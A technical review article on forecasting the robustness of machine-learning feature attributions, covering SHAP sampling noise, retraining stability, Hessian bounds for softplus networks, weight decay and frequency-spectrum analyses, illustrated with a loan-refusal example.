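# Forecasting the robustness of feature attributions from data, architecture and training

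## What it means to forecast the robustness of an explanation

A feature attribution is a vector of numbers, each scoring how much one input of a machine-learning model contributed to a single prediction. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use these vectors, usually as ranked lists, to explain a model's decisions. In American consumer credit, a lender that turns down an application must by law give clear reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them, as *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) sets out. An explanation is robust if it stays similar under small changes to the input, the model or the random numbers used to produce it. Forecasting robustness means predicting, before the model is deployed, how much such changes are likely to alter its explanations.

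### One refusal and its changing reasons

Suppose a model refuses an applicant a loan, and the attribution ranks her debt first among the reasons. She corrects a small error in the debt she stated. The model refuses her again, but the attribution now ranks her low income first. This is a failure of input robustness, the property that similar inputs to one fixed model receive similar attributions.

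The reason can also change while her form stays the same, because lenders retrain their models. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) describes an applicant who hears that her salary was the main obstacle and sets about raising it, but the updated model then relies mainly on her credit score. The reason can change even when the model is retrained on the same data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives the example of annual income and debt-to-income ratio, which typically correlate at about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Over 20 retrainings that differ only in the random seed, the top reason can be income about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. Retraining stability means that such models give similar attributions for the same input. One measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of pairs of retrained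 models that rank two given features in opposite orders. On Taiwanese credit-card data, *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that the features with the most and the least predictive power kept steady ranks across models, while the ranks of others varied widely.

Finally, the lender may keep the applicant and the model the same and run the explanation program twice. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, did this with a neural network trained on German credit records. For one confident refusal, the top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, but savings, checking account status and credit history in the second. This is sampling noise, the variation between runs of a randomised explanation method on the same model and input.

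Hwang and colleagues also compared the last two sources of change by varying one seed for training and another for the explanation. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on their small datasets (392 and 988 records), and rerunning the explanation caused more on the large ones (about 45,000 records each). Their explanation seed did not control every random step inside the method, so the separation between the two sources is approximate. Still, a lender who stabilises only the training, or only the explanation, may leave the larger source of disagreement in place.

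The vocabulary is unsettled. Meyer and colleagues complain of this in a footnote and use "robustness" when the model is fixed and "stability" when it changes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use "stability" for small changes of input, which Meyer and colleagues would call "robustness". Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, treat the words as synonyms. The review *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) notes the same habit and also reports a "stability" of feature rankings across cross-validation folds. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) uses "robustness" to mean that several explanation methods agree. Below, "robustness" covers input robustness, retraining stability and low sampling noise.

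Researchers disagree about whether robustness should require different models to have similar explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 sources on evaluating explanations, calls for similar explanations of similar inputs and for repeatable runs, but rejects requiring similar explanations across models, since two models can reach the same output by different reasoning. That seems right for judging the explanation method, which may be describing a changed model correctly. But the changed explanation is still a problem for the applicant who has spent a year raising her income.

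### The explanation methods on one small model

A model with two features is enough to show how the common methods work. Let x₁ be the applicant's income shortfall and x₂ her debt, both in standardised units, and let the refusal score be

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ + 3·max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The lender refuses any score above 1.5. The function max(0, z) is the ReLU, the standard activation function in modern neural networks. Here it makes debt count only where it exceeds the shortfall. The applicant starts at (1, 1.1) with a score of 2.3, and her correction moves her to (1, 0.9) with a score of 2.0.

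The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of f, which measure how fast the score changes with each feature. It equals (−1, 3) where debt exceeds the shortfall and (2, 0) elsewhere. Her correction moves her across the line x₁ = x₂, so the top feature changes from debt to income.

SmoothGrad softens such jumps by averaging the gradients at n noisy copies of the input (*SmoothGrad*, 2017). With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, a copy of the first input lands on the high-debt side with probability 0.556, which gives an expected attribution of (0.33, 1.67). Runs with ten copies will scatter around that value. For example, five copies on the high-debt side give (0.5, 1.5), and seven give (−0.1, 2.1).

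LIME also draws random points around the input, but it needs only the model's outputs at those points. It fits a simple model to them, often a linear one, and uses the coefficients as the attribution. Vascotto and colleagues call LIME unstable by design because each call draws new points, so the coefficients can change in size or even in sign. With Gaussian noise and equally weighted points, the linear coefficients approach SmoothGrad's expected values as the sample grows, but other weightings would give different values.

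Single-feature removal replaces one feature with a reference value and measures how much the output falls. With zero as the reference, removing the shortfall raises the first applicant's score from 2.3 to 3.3, so the shortfall's contribution is −1.0. Removing the debt lowers the score from 2.3 to 2.0, so the debt's contribution is 0.3.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory and averages such differences over every order in which the features could arrive. Write v(S) for the model's output when only the features in the set S are present, and d for the number of features. Then the share of feature i is

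φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave i out. Two features have two orders. The shortfall adds 2.0 if it comes first and −1.0 if it comes second, so its share is 0.5; debt adds 3.3 or 0.3, so its share is 1.8. Together they make up 2.3, the full difference from the reference score of zero. The number of sets doubles with each feature, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20. SHAP, the family of methods that brought Shapley values into machine learning, therefore often works from samples. It commonly fills in the absent features from a background dataset, and a fresh draw of that background is one source of the sampling noise above.

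| Method | Attribution at (1, 1.1) | Attribution at (1, 0.9) | Change in attribution ÷ change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (−1, 3) | (2, 0) | 21.2 |
| SmoothGrad, expected value | (0.33, 1.67) | (0.67, 1.33) | 2.4 |
| Single-feature removal | (−1.0, 0.3) | (−0.7, 0) | 2.1 |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 1.8) | (0.65, 1.35) | 2.4 |

The methods disagree at each point because they measure different things, so their disagreement is not a lack of robustness. Even a single method's attributions depend on the reference point. If the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the first applicant's Shapley values are (0, 0.3). Sarpong and Commey work through a similar case and conclude that both attributions are valid relative to their reference points.

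Retraining can also change the gradient without changing the decision. Suppose shortfall and debt nearly coincide across the training data, and a second training run produces g(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂. At (1, 0.9), the score drops from 2.0 to 1.8 and the lender still refuses, but the gradient changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2).

### Lipschitz constant, Hessian and measures of change

The Lipschitz constant L of a function h generalizes the last column of the table. It is the largest value of ‖h(a) − h(b)‖ / ‖a − b‖ over all pairs of distinct points a and b. The function can be the prediction or the attribution, and L can differ enormously between them. For the small model, L of the prediction is √10, about 3.2, the length of its steepest gradient. The gradient attribution has no finite L, because halving the step across the line doubles the ratio of 21.2, and repeated halving increases it without limit.

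Most users don't need a maximum over all pairs of inputs. Agarwal and colleagues restate the local version that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, which takes the largest ratio only over small perturbations of one input that don't change the predicted class.

When the explanation is a gradient, such ratios depend on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of f. A small step δ changes the gradient by roughly Hδ, so the explanation can change quickly where f is strongly curved. The ReLU has no second derivative at its bend, but replacing it with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, makes the Hessian exist everywhere. In the small model, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is then at most 1.5β, which limits the ratio for gradients to 3 when β = 2 and 15 when β = 10. As β grows, softplus approaches the ReLU and this limit increases without bound.

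Researchers mostly use three kinds of score to compare two attribution vectors. Euclidean distance measures how far apart their values are. Top-k overlap depends only on which features are in each vector's top k. It is usually measured with the Jaccard index, the size of the two lists' intersection divided by the size of their union, so two top-three lists with two features in common score 2/4. Rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares the entire order and runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

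The choice of measure matters a good deal. The vectors (0.31, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.31) are only 0.014 apart, but they rank different features first. Hwang and colleagues found a similar pattern on a consumer-credit dataset. For every model and three ways of drawing the background, the share of reruns whose distance exceeded a randomised reference level rounded to 0%. Between 10% and 65% of reruns exceeded the corresponding level for top-three overlap. The two levels come from different random models, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but the top-three lists were clearly changing.

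Rank correlation can also mislead, because long lists contain many features that hardly matter. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared rankings of 47 features from different kinds of model. The rankings correlated at between 0.83 and 0.98, but their mean top-five overlap was only 0.44. Across 190 pairs of training seeds, top-five overlap averaged 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests and 0.38 for a simple neural network. Correlation over the full ranking ordered the models differently. A forecast of "robust explanations" is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure of robustness.

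### Robustness without faithfulness

Faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution reflects how the model computes its output, is a separate property from robustness, and no robustness bound establishes it. For example, an explanation method that returns the same vector for every applicant has a Lipschitz constant of zero and no sampling noise, and its output stays the same when the model is retrained, but that output carries no information about the model.

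Audits that combine robustness and fidelity into one score can reward an explanation for being constant. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures the two properties independently, then adds them with weights that sum to one. With equal weights, a constant explanation gets half the maximum trust score even if its fidelity is zero. The framework's SHAP variant for trees also produced explanations that were zero for every feature on some overfitted models. The framework adds a tiny constant before normalising, so two all-zero vectors become identical and score as perfectly robust.

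Hwang and colleagues report a less artificial case, in which condensing SHAP's background data into cluster centres greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the consumer-credit data, 89% of the resulting explanations differed from the full-background explanation by more than the top-three reference level, compared with 6% when background rows were drawn at random. The condensed background defines a different Shapley value, which the method estimated consistently.

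An explanation should also sometimes change with the input. Both gradients in the small model are correct, because the score responds to debt on only one side of the line. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) proves that for differentiable models the gradient is the only attribution that is faithful in a strict local sense, meaning that its scores match the output's response to very small steps. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an explanation ought to vary where the model's behaviour does. However, making an explanation more robust does not always make it less faithful. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measures faithfulness over larger perturbations and shows, in theory and in experiments, that the right amount of smoothing can improve both.

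### What is known before training and what only after it

Before training, a developer has the dataset, the planned architecture and the training settings. The developer therefore knows the number of features and their correlations, the activation function, and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights, written γ). After training but before release, the developer also has the weights and can run the model on held-out data. Statements made at either stage count as forecasts because both stages precede deployment.

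The small model shows how easy it is to confuse the stages. Its curvature cap of 1.5β combines a factor set by the activation function with one that depends on training. The second derivative of softplus never exceeds β/4, which is known once β is chosen. The remaining factor of 6 comes from the weights inside and outside the softplus, which training determines. A bound computed from trained weights is not a forecast from data and architecture alone, however general its formula. It becomes one only if the architecture or the training procedure guarantees a limit on those weights in advance, and that limit will usually be looser than the value the trained model has.

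Published bounds often mix quantities known before training with quantities known only afterwards. The retraining bound from Meyer and colleagues contains γ, the distance between the old and new datasets, and the Lipschitz constant of the first trained model. The developer sets γ beforehand, but she has to assume the distance until the new data arrive and cannot know the Lipschitz constant until the first model is trained. Meyer and colleagues present the bound as a guide to which modelling choices help, and say that it does not give tight numerical estimates. Each result below is therefore labelled with the stage at which it applies.

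Retraining stability can't be determined from one trained model's weights alone, because it also depends on the models that other seeds or other data would have produced. Measuring robustness directly can be slow. One SHAP configuration that Hwang and colleagues tested, with 9,000 applicants, took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor, and five repetitions took five times as long. A forecast can be useful without guaranteeing a bound on the change in attributions for every pair of inputs. It may instead bound astuteness, the probability that the attributions of two nearby inputs from the data distribution differ by no more than a set multiple of the distance between the inputs.

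## How activation functions and weights limit changes in gradient explanations

The cap of 1.5β on the curvature of the small loan model is one case of a bound that holds for every twice-differentiable model f. Suppose the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ. At each point on the line, the Hessian H gives the rate at which the gradient changes, so the whole change is an integral:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ) δ dt.

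Multiplying δ by H lengthens it by at most a factor ‖H‖, the largest absolute eigenvalue of H. Taking the largest such factor on the line gives

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max ‖H‖ · ‖δ‖.

If the path is curved, its length replaces ‖δ‖. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) derived this form of the bound in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* to limit how far an attacker can move an explanation by altering the input. They measure H by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This is never smaller than the largest eigenvalue, so their bound is valid but looser.

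### The Hessian of a softplus network

The slope of softplus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, is s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−βz)). It rises from 0 to 1 as z increases and sets how much a unit's weights contribute to the gradient. The second derivative of softplus is β·s(1 − s), which is at most β/4 because s(1 − s) peaks at 1/4, when s = 1/2.

Now take a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = Σ aⱼ·softplus(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, bⱼ is its bias and aⱼ is its output weight. Differentiating twice gives

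H = Σ aⱼ · softplus″(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) · wⱼwⱼᵀ.

The matrix wⱼwⱼᵀ has norm ‖wⱼ‖², so the triangle inequality yields

‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ‖².

The loan model has a linear term, which has no curvature, and a single unit with a = 3 and w = (−1, 1). For this unit, (β/4)·3·2 = 1.5β, the same value as before.

For a larger example, take 50 hidden units with output weights of 0.1 and input-weight norms of 1. The sum is 5, so the bound on the Hessian is 12.5 at β = 10 and 6.25 at β = 5. A step of length 0.01 then changes the gradient by at most 0.125 in the first case and 0.0625 in the second. Doubling the input weights would quadruple these limits, which would cancel a fourfold cut in β.

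For ReLU, β is infinite, so the bound is too. The gradient still changes by a finite amount, because each ReLU gate can only switch between 0 and 1. Each unit whose bend the step crosses changes the gradient by 0.1, so all 50 together change it by at most 5. The softplus network's gradient can also change by at most 5, so its bound at β = 10 is informative only for steps shorter than 0.4.

The worst case is also unlikely, because it requires all 50 units to be at the middle of their bends for the same input, with weight vectors along the same line and output weights of the same sign. If the 50 weight vectors were at right angles to one another, the largest eigenvalue at β = 10 would be at most 0.25 instead of 12.5.

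For typical inputs, the change in a gate depends on β differently. Suppose the weight vectors all point in the same direction, but the biases and the data spread the units' inputs z evenly between −1 and 1. A step of 0.01 along the weights then changes a gate by 0.005·tanh(β/2) on average.

| Activation | Largest possible change in gradient | Average change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 | 0.025 |
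| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.0625 | 0.0247 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0116 |

Reducing β from 10 to 5 halves the worst-case change but lowers the average change by only about 1%. A smaller β spreads each unit's change over a wider range of inputs, and the average falls noticeably only when that range is wider than the one the data occupy.

### Deeper networks

In a deep network, curvature can arise at any layer m. The layers up to m then count twice and the layers above it once. For a fully connected softplus network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

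‖H‖ ≤ (β/4) · Σₘ ‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖,

where m runs from 1 to L and all norms are Frobenius norms. The products become enormous. One of their trained image classifiers has six weight layers with an average norm of 11.24, and its average Hessian norm on data was about 92. A fully connected network with six layers of that norm would have a bound of about 10¹³ at β = 10. The comparison is rough, because the real classifier has convolutional layers, which the theorem does not cover, but no plausible correction would close a gap of eleven orders of magnitude.

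The same work also derives a finite bound for ReLU networks by following a path on which the model's output stays constant and adding up the jumps in the gradient at each bend. If P is the product of all the layers' Frobenius norms, the squared change in the gradient is at most P² times the number of bends crossed. This bound depends only on weights and crossings, which gives a theoretical reason to use weight decay with ReLU as well. However, the gradient of such a network never exceeds P in length, so two gradients can never differ by more than 2P. The theorem improves on that limit only when the path crosses fewer than four bends, and a step through a large network may cross far more.

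### The gradient as the normal of a level surface

Another weakness of a bound on the size of the change is that it depends on the scale of the model's output. If a developer multiplies the output by ten, the gradient and Hessian both grow tenfold, but the ranking of features stays the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues avoided this problem in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) by studying only the direction of the gradient.

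A level surface is the set of inputs that receive the same score. With two features, it is like a contour line on a map, and the gradient points uphill at right angles to it. As an input moves along a curved contour, the gradient's direction turns. Curvature is the rate of this turning, in radians per unit of distance, and for a circle of radius r it is 1/r. Over a path of length d on the surface, the direction can therefore turn by at most the largest curvature times d.

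The surface's curvature along a unit tangent vector t is |tᵀHt| / ‖∇f‖, where H is the Hessian. The softplus bound on H limits this curvature to βC, where C depends on the weights and on the smallest gradient length in the neighbourhood. The theorem requires that length to stay above some positive number, because a short gradient can change direction sharply after a very small step. The theorem also uses distance along the surface, and two inputs that are close in a straight line can be far apart on a strongly curved surface.

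In the loan model, the curvature at the middle of the bend is 0.76β, so at β = 10 a step of 0.01 along the contour there turns the gradient by about four degrees. Between points far enough along the contour on either side of the bend, the gradient still turns the full 108 degrees, from (2, 0) to (−1, 3), whatever β is.

The geometry was meant to explain an attack on explanations of VGG-16, an image classifier with ReLU activations. Dombrowski and colleagues altered photographs almost invisibly until the explanation of one image resembled that of another. They tried 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001.

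Their remedy was to replace ReLU with softplus when computing the explanation, while leaving the deployed model unchanged. A β of around one largely restored the original explanations. β is unusually easy to control because a developer can choose it even after training, but the explanation then describes a smoothed copy of the model. DenseNet-121 needed a larger β than the other networks for its softplus explanations to resemble its ReLU ones.

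### Experiments with smoother training

In the 2020 experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues applied the smoothing during training. They trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used five strengths of weight decay γ with ReLU and with softplus at β = 10, 5, 1 and 0.5. They trained another 120 softplus networks with a penalty on the squared Hessian norm at the training images.

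Computing the full Hessian H for every image would be too slow, so its Frobenius norm was estimated with random vectors. If the entries of a vector v are independent standard normal numbers, the expected value of ‖Hv‖² is the squared Frobenius norm of H, and computing Hv takes only one more backward pass through the network. A single random vector already gave a relative error of about 6%.

To test robustness, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared each gradient explanation before and after. They summed the absolute scores over the three colour channels, rescaled the result to sum to one, and computed the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two explanations have the same pattern. The table shows some of their results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range.

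| Activation | Weight decay γ | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | none | 85.8% | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.6% | 0.45 | – |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.1% | 0.62 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | none | 85.6% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | none | 88.8% | 0.49 | 92 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.0005 | none | 88.8% | 0.53 | 60 |
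| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | none | 86.8% | 0.63 | 28 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.005 | none | 86.1% | 0.64 | 9.5 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 85.7% | 0.73 | 21 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.2% | 0.73 | 18 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.5% | 0.88 | 3.1 |

All three measures helped, consistent with the theory. Moderate weight decay also raised accuracy, but at γ = 0.01 the ReLU network's accuracy fell to 81.4%. The measures also helped Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a line from a reference input. With the Hessian penalty at 10⁻⁶, β = 10 and γ = 0.0005, its correlation rose from 0.53 to 0.82.

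The sizes of the effects fit the bound less well. With γ = 0.0005, lowering β from 10 to 1 should cut the bound tenfold if the weights stay the same. The average weight norm stayed almost constant, at 11.2 and 11.9, but the measured Hessian norm fell only about threefold. Switching from ReLU to softplus with β = 10 replaced an infinite bound with a finite one but raised the correlation only from 0.45 to 0.49. This agrees with the 50-unit example, where the same switch barely altered the average change. The steps were also fairly long, since noise of 2.5% on each of the 3,072 numbers in an image adds up to a distance of about 1.4 times the input range.

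The bound can rank networks in the wrong order. A ReLU network with γ = 0.005 reached a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.34 for a softplus network with β = 10 and no weight decay, even though only the softplus network of the two has a finite bound.

Even the measured Hessian norm does not reliably predict the correlation. Softplus with β = 10 and γ = 0.005 had a Hessian norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64. Training without weight decay but with a Hessian penalty of 10⁻⁶ gave a norm more than twice as large and a higher correlation, 0.73. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the gradient as well as the Hessian. Correlation does not depend on overall size, so it should follow the ratio of the two, as in the curvature formula. The experiments do not report the gradient lengths needed to check this.

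These results come from one small network at each setting. Because the perturbations were random, the results are evidence about typical changes rather than the worst case, which the theorems address.

### What later work changes

Later work supports the mathematics. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the argument that ReLU leaves the Hessian norm unbounded while softplus bounds it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) rederives the one-unit case and extends it to Integrated Gradients. The bound for Integrated Gradients also depends on the activation's largest slope and the input's distance from the reference input, so it is looser when the reference is farther away.

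Very small values of β also cause a problem, because softplus equals (ln 2)/β at zero, which grows without limit as β shrinks. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) shows that this offset grows with depth too. Applying n softplus functions in a row to an input of zero gives ln(n + 1)/β, which is 4.8 for ten layers at β = 0.5. The paper proposes centred softplus, which shifts the function to pass through zero without changing its curvature.

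The contrast between ReLU and softplus matters less than it did in 2020, because designers of recent networks mostly choose smooth activations. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes GELU and SiLU as the norm. The second derivative is at most about 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU, the same limits as for softplus with β of about 3.2 and 2, respectively. Choosing either activation in effect fixes β before training, though a transformer's attention layers add curvature that the theorem for fully connected networks does not cover. In the same paper, the proposed stabilising method was as effective on ReLU-based networks as on smooth ones, which is further evidence that an infinite worst-case bound is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour.

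Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured the curvature of decision boundaries, the surfaces on which a model gives two classes equal scores. A boundary is a level surface of the difference between those scores, so its curvature determines how fast the gradient of that difference turns along it. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training, which adds images altered to fool the network, produced flatter boundaries than ordinary training but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 90.8%. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a much larger WideResNet made little difference, although the curvature check on the larger network covered only ten images.

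This supports the view that curvature depends more on training than on architecture. It does not test the forecast from β, because all the networks in the curvature analysis used the same smooth activation, ELU. Paiton and colleagues also did not measure attributions, and curvature may be quite different around inputs far from the boundary. They found much larger curvature in the directions that lead to the nearest boundaries than in random ones, and the advantage of adversarial training was smaller in random directions. An adversarial change to an input would therefore meet more curvature than a random error in the same model.

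The study also argues that several earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong, but this objection does not affect the 2019 theorem, whose proof uses only directions along the surface. In the study's test on spheres, a 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues has an average error of exactly 1/(n·r) for every dimension n and radius r. Counting a zero for the direction perpendicular to the surface as an extra curvature would produce the same error.

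### How much β and weight decay settle in advance

Fixing β does not by itself limit the Hessian, because the weights can offset it. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with β = 10 can be rewritten with β = 1 and give identical outputs. With one hidden layer, this means multiplying the input weights and biases by ten and dividing the output weights by ten, which leaves the bound (β/4)·Σ|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖² unchanged. When they trained networks from scratch, the networks did not learn this rescaling, and weight norms hardly varied with β. Lowering β therefore worked in those experiments because training did not offset it, which the theorem does not guarantee.

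Weight decay makes a true guarantee possible before training. It adds (γ/2)·R² to the training loss, where R² is the sum of all squared weights. In a two-class problem with the usual logarithmic loss, a network whose weights and biases are all zero has a total loss of ln 2. If training ends at a total no higher than that, R² is at most (2 ln 2)/γ. For one hidden layer, the sum Σ|aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖² is largest when a single unit holds all the weight, which leads to

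‖H‖ ≤ 0.157 · β / γ^1.5.

This bound requires only the two settings and the condition on the final loss. With β = 10 and γ = 0.005, it equals about 4,400, compared with 12.5 for the network of 50 units above. The bound is so loose because it doesn't depend on the data and must therefore hold even for the worst possible dataset.

The sharper bound depends on the data only through the trained weights. It does not account for where the inputs lie relative to the bends, although the 50-unit example shows that this can determine the typical change. The bound also assumes a fixed model, so the effect of β and γ on retraining needs a separate analysis.

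A developer who has already trained similar networks can use their weight norms as an estimate. In the 2020 experiments, the average norm in ReLU networks fell from 30.8 without weight decay to 11.4 at γ = 0.0005 and 4.8 at γ = 0.005. This estimate is more realistic than the guarantee, but only if training on new data produces weights of similar size.

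## What a network's frequency spectrum says about its gradients

How much a gradient typically changes depends on how the model's output varies over the distances between real inputs. A power spectrum describes this variation at each scale. Under mild conditions, a function is a sum of waves, and its power spectrum S(ω) gives the squared amplitude of the wave at each frequency ω.

A single wave, a·sin(ωx), has a slope of up to aω and a curvature of up to aω². With a = 0.01 and ω = 100, the wave changes the prediction by at most 0.01, but its slope reaches 1 and its curvature reaches 100. Changing x by π/100, about 0.03, can turn the slope from 1 to −1. Such a wave would barely affect measured accuracy, yet it can determine the sign of the attribution.

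Differentiating a function multiplies its power spectrum by ω², and differentiating twice multiplies it by ω⁴. The stability of gradients therefore depends on how fast power falls at high frequencies. The bend in a ReLU produces waves whose amplitudes fall as 1/ω², so their power falls as 1/ω⁴. Differentiating twice cancels this decay and leaves equal power at every frequency, which is why the Hessian bound for ReLU is infinite. Softplus multiplies each of these amplitudes by (πω/β)/sinh(πω/β). At β = 10, this factor is 0.27 for ω = 10 and about 10⁻¹² for ω = 100, so β sets a soft cutoff. Larger input weights raise the cutoff, just as they loosen the Hessian bound.

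In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) showed that networks learn low frequencies faster than high ones. They also found that high frequencies become easier to learn when the data lie on a more complicated surface, so the high-frequency tail of a network's spectrum depends on the dataset as well as the activation function.

### From pixel values to the pattern of a map

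The ω above describes how the score varies as a pixel's value changes. An image's attribution map also has a spatial spectrum, which describes how the map varies from one pixel to the next and measures how grainy it looks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that, when neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, the tail of the network's power spectrum is proportional to the tail of the spatial power spectrum of its input gradient.

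Suppose, for example, that the score includes a term a·sin(ωx) for each pixel, where x is the pixel's value, and that a row of pixels brightens by 0.01 per step. The gradient along the row is then a wave that repeats about every 6 pixels if ω = 100 and every 63 pixels if ω = 10. A score that varies quickly with pixel value produces a fine-grained map here because pixel values change smoothly along the row. If neighbouring pixels had unrelated values, the map would look like noise at either frequency.

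The proof replaces the sine wave with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another. For ReLU networks, this kernel resembles the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x′|), which has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide. The proof treats one training image and the image to be explained as continuous curves of brightness against position. Near a point where the curves cross, their difference is approximately linear, so moving along the image passes through the kernel's peak, and the peak's sharpness carries over to the attribution map. Further crossings add power to the map's spectrum but don't change how fast it decays with frequency.

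A second result is that smoothing the activation makes the kernel's spectrum decay faster. Its proof mistakenly adds β to a variance, where a Gaussian of precision β adds 1/β. With the correct term, smoothing keeps the kernel away from its sharp point, as the result requires.

A developer can check the assumption about neighbouring inputs before training. Natural images have power-law spectra (Ricci, Merger and Goldt, 2026, *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*), so most of their variation is gradual. However, Mehrpanah and colleagues assume without proof that the features a network learns are as smooth as the images, and acknowledge that this rules out edges. Ricci and colleagues found that simple networks first use correlations between pairs of pixels and later use the information that encodes edges, so the theorem may describe a network less well as training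 proceeds.

The theorem is of little use for lending data because the order of columns in a loan file is arbitrary. Rearranging the columns would change the spatial spectrum of an attribution without changing the model or any feature's score.

### Expected frequency in trained networks

To summarise the spatial spectrum in one number, Mehrpanah and colleagues use the expected frequency,

EF = ∫ ω·S(ω) dω,

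where ω is now the spatial frequency and S is the map's power spectrum, averaged over directions and scaled to a total of one. A map with three quarters of its power at frequency 2 and one quarter at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 4. They first replace each pixel's score by its rank, so the overall size of the gradient does not affect the result.

In plain convolutional networks with softplus activations, expected frequency rose with β on average on all three datasets tested: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection). Networks with the same β still varied noticeably. Training used ten seeds per dataset and stopped at a fixed validation accuracy, 80% for Fashion-MNIST, 70% for CIFAR-10 and 60% for Imagenette, so that the networks compared had similar performance. For a network on Imagenette, the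 average expected frequency over 1,000 images was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9 (both multiplied by 10⁴).

Without the stopping rule, the trend with β was less clear in Imagenette networks trained for about 200 epochs, and the smoother networks ended with lower accuracy.

Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values during training, also made the spectrum's tail considerably heavier. Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, raised the tail slightly, while depth and Gaussian noise in the training images made little difference. In a vision transformer, expected frequency was higher with the smoother GELU (0.248) than with ReLU (0.239), the opposite of the forecast from the activation. The theorem's kernel may not describe transformers.

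Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the high-frequency noise in the gradients to max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small patch. Its gradient goes to only one pixel in the patch, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. In a ResNet-50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling step, and an untrained network showed a similar trend. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling reduced the effect. The developer can therefore anticipate this part of the noise from the architecture alone.

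### SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter

Averaging the gradient of a·sin(ωx) over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives

aω·exp(−σ²ω²/2)·cos(ωx).

Differentiation multiplies each frequency component by ω, which strengthens high frequencies, and averaging multiplies it by the exponential, which weakens them. The product of these two factors peaks at ω = 1/σ. This makes SmoothGrad a band-pass filter, which keeps a middle range of frequencies, as Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) point out in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*. Doubling σ halves the frequency that SmoothGrad weights most heavily.

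Smoothing can reverse a feature ranking. For the score sin(x₁) + 0.02·sin(100x₂) at (0, 0), the raw gradient is (1, 2), so x₂ ranks first. With σ = 0.01, the expected SmoothGrad attribution is (1.00, 1.21), but with σ = 0.05 the attribution to x₂ is almost zero and x₁ ranks first. The order changes at σ of about 0.012. Both rankings are correct for the model, because x₂ matters more for tiny input changes and x₁ for larger ones.

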